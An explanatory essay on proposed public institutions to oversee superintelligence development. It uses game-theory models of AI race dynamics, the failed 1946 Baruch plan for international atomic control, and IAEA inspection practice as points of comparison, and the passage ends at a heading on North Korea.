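# Government institutions to oversee superintelligence, and the arguments for and against them

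## Why competing developers may need an authority above them

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it or knows for certain that it can be built. Several companies are trying, and a growing number of governments, researchers and company executives want a public body to oversee them. Their proposals include an agency that would inspect AI projects much as international inspectors visit nuclear plants, a treaty to halt development, a shared international laboratory, and regulators with the power to fine. Most of these are top-down oversight, in which a public authority above the competitors sets and enforces rules. The alternative is for the competitors to agree on restraint among themselves.

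Supporters say that competition pushes developers to take risks that none of them wants, and that only an authority above them can stop this. Opponents say that the authority would not work, would end up serving the firms it regulates (regulatory capture), or would itself hold too much power.

The argument has become urgent because the developers say superintelligence is near. When the forecast *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was published in April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level across the board, within five years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030, and rival executives expect it sooner (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). Altman's claims about the "singularity", the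 point where AI advances too fast for people to follow, don't fix a date because the word has no agreed threshold. He said in July 2026 that it had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026), and in December that the world was about to reach it (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026).

More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" by late July 2026, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, according to the text reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. AI systems would then do the work that makes their successors more capable, a loop known as recursive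 self-improvement. The signatories have commercial reasons to promote the technology, but they also see unreleased models that outsiders don't.

### The incentive problem

The companies and state projects that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, are under pressure to cut back on safety because others may get ahead. This pressure is called race dynamics. Whoever gets to superintelligence first probably takes most of the gain, but if the system escapes control, the harm falls on everyone, including rivals who were careful. A developer that slows down alone gives up its chance of the gain and removes little of the risk, because others carry on.

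At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. He thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange. By July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a near-consensus among the American companies that a slowdown might be needed but that no company could risk going first. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic's conditions for a real pause are that several well-resourced developers in several countries stop on the same terms and that each can check the others.

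Some of them have gone on to ask for legislation. In a January 2026 passage that Lockwood reproduces in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei wrote that he saw legislation as the only solution. Altman said in the December interview that governments would need to limit how far AI may surpass people. Suspicion is fair when market leaders ask for regulation, since rules can keep newcomers out, but the incentive problem doesn't depend on their sincerity. A small example is enough to show when that problem exists.

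### A worked example

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, two developers each choose to be careful or to hurry. If only one hurries, it always wins. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. The result is safe 95% of the time if the winner was careful and 70% of the time if the winner hurried. When the result is safe, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 20. Otherwise, both get nothing.

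If both developers are careful, each can expect 60 from a safe result (half of 100 plus half of 20), and a 95% chance of safety reduces that to 57. If both hurry, the chance of safety falls to 70%, and each can expect 42. If only one hurries, it can expect 70% of 100, or 70. Its careful rival can expect 70% of 20, or 14, because the world gets the winner's system, and the loser's precautions do not make that system safer.

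| Your payoff | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| You are careful | 57 | 14 |
| You hurry | 70 | 42 |

Each developer does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. It gets 70 instead of 57 if the other doesn't hurry, and 42 instead of 14 if the other does. So both hurry and end up with 42 each, when they could have had 57. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better information about the danger doesn't help, because both developers have already taken the 30% chance of disaster into account. A promise not to hurry doesn't help either, because each developer does better by breaking it.

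If an authority detects hurrying with probability *q* and fines the culprit *F*, a developer that hurries expects to lose *qF*. To keep two careful developers from hurrying, *qF* must exceed 13, the gap between 70 and 57. To make a developer choose care when its rival is already hurrying, *qF* must exceed 28, the gap between 42 and 14. Preventing a race therefore takes less than half the penalty needed to stop one. Detection matters as much as the size of the fine. An authority that catches half of all hurriers can keep both developers careful with a fine just over 26, but one that catches a tenth needs a fine over 130, which is more than the whole prize. The authority must also catch a hurrier before it builds superintelligence, because a fine means little to a company that has just built the most powerful technology in the world.

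Now suppose hurrying is more dangerous than that, and a hurried system is safe only half the time. A developer that hurries alone gets 50 and its careful rival gets 10. If both hurry, each gets 30, and if both are careful, each still gets 57. Neither careful developer gains by hurrying, so mutual care is stable without a fine. Mutual hurrying is also stable, because a developer that turns careful on its own drops from 30 to 10. The outcome therefore depends on what each expects of the other. On these numbers, a developer should be careful if it thinks the probability *p* that its rival will be careful is more than about 74%, which is where 57*p* + 10(1 − *p*) exceeds 50*p* + 30(1 − *p*). Reliable information and some assurance may be enough to make it that confident.

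This is a large part of why people who judge the danger differently want different institutions. Someone who believes the 70% figure wants an authority that can punish developers who hurry. Someone who believes the 50% figure may settle for inspectors who report what they find. Someone who thinks hurrying is 94% safe will see little point in either. Two developers who hurry would then get 56.4 each, so perfect cooperation would gain each of them only 0.6, while the expected fine needed to secure it would have to exceed 37. The developers may also disagree with each other, and an arrangement that relies on shared fear can fail if one of them is less afraid. A developer that believes the 70% figure will hurry, and a rival that believes the 50% figure will then hurry in reply.

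### When knowing more makes things worse

The best-known formal model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, each of *n* teams receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with all values equally likely, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the AI first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher *μ* is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on cutting safety.

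When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety *s* by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by about *ε/μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing to a rival. The cut also adds *ε* of risk in the 1-in-*n* case where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = *μ/(en)*, so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ/(en)*, or zero once *μ* reaches *en*. As one would expect, that chance rises with the number of teams *n* and their enmity *e*, and falls as skill matters more (a larger *μ*).

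The surprise comes when the teams learn where they stand. With *μ* set at 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. Teams that don't know their position all choose the same moderate level of safety. Once a team knows its own capability, the weak ones gamble. Once every team knows everything, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, so a leader with a rival at its heels takes few precautions. (The order of the last two columns can flip. When both *μ* and enmity are low, full public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.)

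That result counts against any institution whose main job is to tell competitors about each other, but it depends on the teams choosing their safety once, with no chance to watch and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction of top speed. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is high enough, the firms can sustain restraint without any government, because a breach by either would set off a race. But if firms can hide their internal progress for a while before release, one that cheats can build a lead before the other responds. At middling levels of risk, restraint collapses once this delay is too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having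 an outside evaluator work inside the companies.

Information about a rival is dangerous when a developer can respond only by taking a bigger gamble. It is useful when the developer can answer restraint with restraint, but even then it can also do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is irreversible, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. They also find that every equilibrium ends in disaster if the firms trust each other too little and learn of a stop only after a delay.

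The 2026 model of pacing also bears on whom an authority would serve. It has two cutoffs for the level of risk, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Here *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. Below the lower cutoff, the firms race. Between the two, racing and restraint are both stable, as in the 50% version of the worked example. Above the upper cutoff, all-out racing is no longer stable. If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If *g* rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes voluntary restraint easier.

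Below the lower cutoff, each firm earns more from a mutual race than from mutual restraint, even after allowing for the disaster, so the firms are not trapped in the race. But the model counts only the firms' own profits and leaves out the effects on everyone else. Developers in the worked example have reason to welcome an authority because it rescues them from each other. Here an authority would have to protect the public from developers who are content to race, and it should expect them to resist.

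### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

The case for racing to build superintelligence is strongest between states. The argument that the United States must get there first assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, one that overrides even nuclear deterrence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants this assumption and uses its consequences to argue against racing.

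A rival that sees a project nearing a decisive advantage has a strong reason to sabotage it, or to attack its data centres while it still can. A rival that can steal the research will keep pace, so the leader gains nothing by racing, and one that can't steal it has more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related argument that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A decisive advantage also requires a very sudden leap in capability, because a gradual one would give others time to catch up or intervene, and sudden leaps are the hardest to control. A system that could overpower foreign armies would also let the few people who command it overpower their own country.

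Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which neither wants to race unless the other does. In their illustration, two states that cooperate get 10 each and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, compared with a threshold of 74% in the worked example. This is why they think verification, meaning inspection or measurement to check that a party keeps its commitments, can be far from perfect and still work.

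This conclusion depends on the 2. If the figure were 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman reasonably support the low figure by arguing that the technology is dangerous, but a government that trusts its own engineers will choose a higher one. In their own example, the United States goes ahead if it is 90% confident that it can control the system and sees a 20% chance that China will otherwise build one. They answer that an agreement could lower the 20%, but their argument does not reduce the United States' confidence that it can control the system.

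*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) poses a more direct challenge. It argues that if being second is bad enough, even an enormous disaster deters nobody, because both sides suffer it whoever causes it, so it doesn't affect which choice is better. In the worked example, a developer whose rival is hurrying gets a payoff of 60 times the chance of safety if it hurries too, and 20 times the same chance if it doesn't. Hurrying is therefore better whether that chance is 70%, 50% or 1%. Greater danger can keep two careful developers careful, but it never gives one developer a reason to stop racing while its rival continues. Katzke and Futerman may well be right about states that have not yet started racing, but once states are racing, somebody has to get both to stop at the same time, which is harder than reassuring them.

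People disagree about how bad it is to come second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that losing is much less frightening if the winner doesn't get a decisive advantage. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find the same in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less the states have to fear catastrophe for a joint pause to be stable. The model also includes a case that the symmetrical examples miss, in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. Trust would not help in that case, because the laggard prefers to race even when it knows the leader will pause.

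### Restraint without a central authority

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, is the obvious person to cite against this argument. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that looked after a shared resource for centuries under their own rules. Theorists had long held that people who share a pasture or a fishery will ruin it unless the state steps in or somebody owns it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear membership, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and increased for repeat offences. Ostrom also recorded failures and never claimed that self-government always works.

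Some of Ostrom's findings apply to frontier AI developers, who are few, know one another well, and expect to go on dealing with one another. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist, which is close to what Ostrom's villagers did. But when a villager cheated, his neighbours lost some grass, and they could fine him and try again the next summer. Small penalties that grow with repetition suit a harm that people can survive several times. The villagers also bore most of the damage themselves, whereas most of the people a runaway AI would hurt have no say in what the developers agree. Ostrom's work is good evidence that an agreement among competitors can last without an authority above them, but it is much weaker evidence for a case where people may not recover from the first serious breach.

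Another advantage of Törbel's rule was that anyone could count cows. The closest equivalent in AI is counting chips. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers while it processes data, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). More compute has generally meant a more capable model, and the amount used to train the top models grew about 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Regulators have used 10^25 FLOP as a threshold above which a model gets extra scrutiny. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and is busy 40% of the time completes about 3.5 × 10^21 in a hundred days, so a developer would need roughly 2,900 of them to reach the threshold in that time. Chips are physical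 objects that pass through a traceable supply chain, and the largest data centres are hard to hide from satellites. For this reason, many researchers give chips the role that uranium and plutonium play in nuclear control, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies. Unlike a limit on cows, however, a fixed compute limit allows more capable models each year, because algorithms improve and need fewer operations to reach the same capability.

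### What an institution can do about it

An institution can change the game between competing developers in five ways, and the bodies proposed for AI differ mainly in which of these ways they use.

An authority above the developers can set rules, but it must first decide what counts as hurrying. The worked example assumed an answer. In reality, developers disagree about it, and the answer changes. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, so a legislature that takes three years to make a rule will be regulating models that are no longer in use.

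An authority can verify that developers are complying, which raises *q*. In the more dangerous version of the game, this may be enough. But inspectors who can confirm that a rival is complying may also learn things the rival wants to keep secret. Katzke and Futerman cite research that attributes the rarity of arms control to this problem.

The authority can punish, which supplies *F*. The simplest punishment is a fine, but cutting off access to chips or to a market can serve the same purpose, as could military force.

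The authority can also use rewards. Suppose it takes part of the winner's 100 and gives it to the loser. Two careful developers still average 57 each, but a lone hurrier now averages 70% of a smaller prize. Once the transfer exceeds about 19, a developer no longer gains by hurrying against a careful rival, and nobody has to detect who hurried. But someone must be able to collect from the winner.

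The authority could instead build the technology itself. If no one outside its project is racing, the project gets 95 by being careful and 70 by hurrying, on the same numbers, so it needs no fine to keep it careful. But whoever runs the project would hold all the power that competitors would otherwise have shared.

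## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under one international authority

For part of 1946, the United States officially wanted an international authority to take over atomic energy and run it for everyone. It was the only country with atomic bombs, and had dropped two on Japan in August 1945. That November it declared with Britain and Canada that no nation could keep a monopoly on the weapon. The new United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee to prepare the American position for the commission.

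Acheson's committee passed the problem to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power and development agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other three were executives at Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. They worked nearly full-time for more than seven weeks, and all five agreed on the plan they presented in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Historians call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

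### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, the obvious plan, in which nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check. Atomic energy is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both valuable civilian uses and uses that can cause mass harm, and the two share most of their steps. A country that wants electricity and a country that wants bombs both mine and refine uranium. Both may then concentrate uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily, or run reactors that turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. An inspector at a legal plant therefore has to judge what the owner intends to do with the product.

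The consultants cited an estimate that guarding against diversion at one uranium separation plant would take 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, question officials of any rank, and keep track of where scientists and probably students worked. Few good scientists would want such a job, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind the people they were inspecting. They could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The promise would also be fragile, because any nation that suspected a rival of cheating would have a reason to start cheating too.

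If an international body owns every uranium mine, however, anyone else who opens one breaks the law, whatever the uranium is for. An inspector only has to find the mine. Barnard and colleagues called this a "red light". Ownership settles in advance what counts as cheating. In the terms of the worked example, it also raises *q*, the chance of catching a cheat, without requiring a large number of inspectors.

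The new body was to be called the Atomic Development Authority. It would run mines, reactors and laboratories. It would also do research on atomic explosives, so that it knew at least as much as anyone trying to evade it. Its engineers would visit national plants to give advice, and would see what was going on there.

### Which activities were dangerous

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning that into a weapon. They divided the field like this:

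| The Authority alone | Nations and companies, lightly supervised |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, less strictly, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium-235 | Running small research reactors |
| Running reactors that make plutonium and plants that extract it | Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel |
| Research on atomic explosives | Most other atomic research |

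The division was possible because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, occurred in high concentrations only in unusual geological conditions, and had few commercial uses. The consultants wrote that control would have been vastly harder if people could have gotten atomic energy from clay or iron.

The plan's weak point was denaturing, which meant mixing the fuel with another form of the same element so that it would still run a reactor but wouldn't readily explode. The consultants thought that a country diverting such fuel from a power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs, though they admitted that new methods could change this. Doubts arose at once, and within two weeks of publication General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had convened its leading scientists to assess the idea, according to the State Department's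 *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode's lessons for AI and other technologies, judge that the hope placed in denaturing was mistaken. The flaw was serious because the consultants expected reactors running on denatured fuel to supply about half of all atomic power.

### If a country seized a plant

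The consultants didn't expect the Authority to defend its plants against the countries they stood in, because a United Nations guard would be only a token force. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized those on its soil, other countries would have similar ones on theirs. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and the other countries wouldn't start far behind the one that seized the plants.

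Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the commission, estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, while one that seized a working plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The plan would therefore have shortened the time needed for breakout, which means leaving or breaking an agreement and reaching the forbidden capability before others can respond. But it would also have made breakout easy to see. Short of war, other countries could mainly respond to this warning by taking over the plants on their own territory and making bombs too. That would have denied the cheat a monopoly but started the arms race that the Authority was meant to prevent.

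### What Baruch changed

Baruch was a 75-year-old financier whom President Truman had chosen partly because Congress liked him. His speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and most of the division between dangerous and safe work. He was friendlier to private industry than the consultants had been, and he wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing a plant or obstructing the Authority. The consultants had deliberately left enforcement out to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history.

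Baruch also wanted to prevent any country from blocking those penalties. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto its decisions, so he proposed that they give up this right for atomic violations. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of its existing ones until the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

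Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. His draft convention banned making or using atomic weapons and required their owners to destroy them within three months of its taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators, and a committee under the Security Council would monitor compliance, subject to the veto. In July he told a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since no inspection could guarantee peace, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The American consultants had also found inspection inadequate, but they concluded that an authority had to own the plants, while Gromyko concluded that everything depended on cooperation between nations. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* records the Dutch delegate's reply to him, a list of earlier weapons bans that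 had failed.

The two sides' stated positions then moved a little closer. According to the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, a Soviet scientific adviser warned in October that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November, Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection. By late December, Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. Kihss (1946), reporting for the New York Herald Tribune, described the veto over punishments as the only major point still in dispute.

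On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, recounts that the council sent the problem back and that the commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948. The talks ended in November 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test.

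### Why the plan failed

Baruch's demand to abolish the veto on punishing violators took up much of the argument, but it was probably the least important issue. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. Abolishing the veto would not have made that war any less terrible, so it added little to the punishment a violator had to fear. But the Soviet Union relied on the veto for protection in an organisation where the United States could usually outvote it.

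The order of concessions was a harder problem. Baruch wanted the Authority to establish early on where the world's uranium was. Wallace objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. He said the United States was asking for both pieces of information while keeping its bombs, factories, bombers and bases, and would then decide whether to continue with the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto.

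Critics blame Baruch for a timetable that favored the United States, but the Acheson-Lilienthal report had already put control of raw materials first and left Washington to decide when to stop making bombs. Chester Barnard and the other consultants left the timetable to diplomats because it would not affect how well the finished system worked. They were right about that, but the American and Soviet governments had to go through each stage before the system was finished. Gromyko's Soviet proposal was just as lopsided, since the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone knew whether the controls worked.

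Smaller steps might have helped, but some of what the two sides would exchange could not be taken back. If the deal collapsed, the United States could reopen a bomb factory, but it would still know where the Soviet Union's mines were. The United States also stood to lose something permanently, though less than the Soviet Union did. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save a capable country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme.

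Soviet secrecy was partly a habit of dictatorship, but it also had a military purpose. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it got the bomb, and American planners were struggling to find targets. International surveyors would have found many of them. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have told the United States enough without Soviet leaders seeing it as a threat to their country's existence.

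American officials thought they had plenty of time. One war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956, and Groves believed that Soviet uranium ore was too poor for a quick programme. Secrecy also misled the Americans about their own strength, and a plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. A government that overrates its lead will ask too much in return for giving it up. Hatz reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union saw the plan for international control as a way to lock in American dominance, and that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. If the first superintelligence decides the contest, rivals may never reach the kind of balance that, on this view, made the treaty possible.

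There is also good evidence that neither government wanted the agreement by the time they were negotiating it. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the American administration had lost any hope of agreement by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda purposes. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Reassurance could have worked only if Stalin wanted the bomb because Truman had one. Gromyko's remark doesn't settle whether he did, but the historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite lean towards the view that Stalin would have wanted it anyway.

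Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the plan's failure had more than enough causes. They think that better policymaking would probably not have saved it, and that it needed something like Stalin's early death or an equal balance of forces. This seems right. Nobody ever ran an Atomic Development Authority, so the episode is poor evidence about whether one would have worked, but it is much better evidence about how hard it is to get a leading country and its pursuer to sign an agreement.

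### How far the comparison with AI goes

Much of the situation in 1946 resembles that of AI today. A few rival AI projects are ahead, and none can count on staying there. In 1946, the consultants expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years, so there was little time to reach an agreement. Hatz notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues have explicitly revived the idea of international control for emerging technologies. The case against relying on inspection may be even stronger for AI than for atomic energy, because a data centre training a useful model and one training a dangerous model can look the same from outside.

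The first difference is who owns the technology. In 1946 a government offered to hand over its own arsenal, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. A government may find it easier to restrain companies than to disarm itself, at least until it sees them as national assets. But an authority that took over the companies' work would have to pay them or expropriate them. The 1946 consultants wondered how to compensate the owners of uranium deposits, which were worth far less than AI companies are.

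The size of the civilian market also makes it harder to find a red light, meaning an activity that nobody has an innocent reason to carry out. Outlawing private uranium mines would have inconvenienced few people in 1946, but AI companies use large training runs to make the products they sell. A compute limit also becomes less effective as algorithms improve, whereas better bomb designs could not remove the need for uranium.

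AI has also had no event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima. The destruction of two cities made people take radical proposals seriously, but agreement still proved impossible. That is discouraging for those who hope to reach an agreement on AI before any disaster. The bombing also led Stalin to speed up the Soviet bomb programme. A dramatic demonstration of what AI can do might likewise win support for control while convincing every rival that it needs the technology.

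The plan's protection against seizure is the part that applies least well to AI. A country that seized a plutonium plant would still have had months of work ahead of it, but one that seized a data centre holding a finished superintelligent model might be able to use the model the same day, leaving other countries no time to catch up. International ownership of AI development would need some other protection against seizure by the host country.

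Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly. In 1957, governments settled for a partial measure by founding an agency that inspects nuclear plants owned by nations, which is close to the arrangement the consultants had rejected.

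## The International Atomic Energy Agency and calls for an AI counterpart

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. It grew out of a speech that President Eisenhower gave to the United Nations in December 1953, when the Soviet Union and Britain also had the bomb. Governments gave the agency two conflicting jobs. It helps countries use nuclear technology, and it uses accounting, monitoring and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In its first decade, it could inspect only where a country had agreed, often as a condition of buying a particular reactor.

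### A bargain between unequal countries

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made inspections widespread. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, it gets access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the members will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

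Many governments would be content without nuclear weapons as long as their neighbours don't have them either. Inspection burdens these governments but also benefits them, because it lets them prove they aren't building a bomb and see evidence that others aren't. The treaty offers much less to a government that wants the bomb whatever its neighbours do.

About 190 countries belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but later left. These four are among the nine countries that have nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s.

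The bargain has two weak points. Countries also learn much of what they need to build a weapon from civilian help. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. And a member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A country can therefore build a nuclear industry with foreign help, under inspection, and then leave and keep the industry.

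### How the inspectors keep count

A country begins by declaring what nuclear material it has and where. It also gives the agency the design of each plant, so that inspectors can decide where to measure. After that the work resembles auditing a bank. Over a set period, the operator's books should satisfy a simple sum:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

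Accounting for nuclear material is easy at an ordinary power station, where inspectors mostly count large fuel assemblies with serial numbers. It is much harder at a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, because every measurement has some error. For example, if a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a typical error (one standard deviation) of 1% is 80 kg. If the agency wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, it can't raise an alarm until about 132 kg seems to be missing. A real loss would have to be about 264 kg to have a 95% chance of setting off that alarm. Doing the accounting monthly reduces this to about 22 kg, if the error shrinks in proportion, but that is still enough for more than one bomb.

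IAEA inspectors use seals and cameras as well as accounting. The seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and the cameras record what happens between visits. When inspectors return, they compare the records with the stock, check the seals and take samples for a laboratory. Some visits come at short notice.

The agency also has to decide how big a loss matters. It uses a unit called the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste along the way. Its traditional targets are as follows:

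| Material | Significant quantity | Time within which the agency aims to detect a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These figures determine how often inspectors visit and how many samples they take, but they don't limit how much material a country may own. The deadlines roughly match the time needed to turn each material into a weapon. Critics have long argued that the amounts are too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium and a modern designer could use less.

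When inspectors find something that a country can't explain, the agency's director general reports it to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can demand answers or a special inspection. It can also find the country in non-compliance and report it to the United Nations Security Council. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that the agency can inspect and recommend but has no authority to punish. The Security Council decides on sanctions or force, and the five countries that can veto its decisions are the same five that the treaty allows to keep their bombs. In the terms of the worked example, the agency supplies *q*, the chance of catching a cheat, and depends on others for *F*, the penalty.

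The agency does all this with a few hundred inspectors, about as many as the 1946 consultants expected a single uranium plant to need. The consultants assumed that someone at every plant would be determined to cheat, but most of the countries the agency inspects want their neighbours to believe that they are following the rules.

### Iraq and the buildings nobody declared

Iraq belonged to the treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared and found it in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered far more intrusive inspections, which uncovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it on the same site that the agency had been visiting. One of its methods for enriching uranium used giant electromagnets, a technique from the American wartime project that most experts considered obsolete. The 1946 consultants had worried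 that inspectors would miss a factory working on an unfamiliar principle, but this technique was well known and inspectors still missed it.

The accounting had worked, but it could show only that declared material was still there, while governments cared about whether the declaration was complete. To address this, the Board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, under which a country must also report uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit undeclared parts of a site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours'. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth, since a few particles of dust may reveal past uranium enrichment in the room. About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a country with something to hide can decline.

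### North Korea's exit

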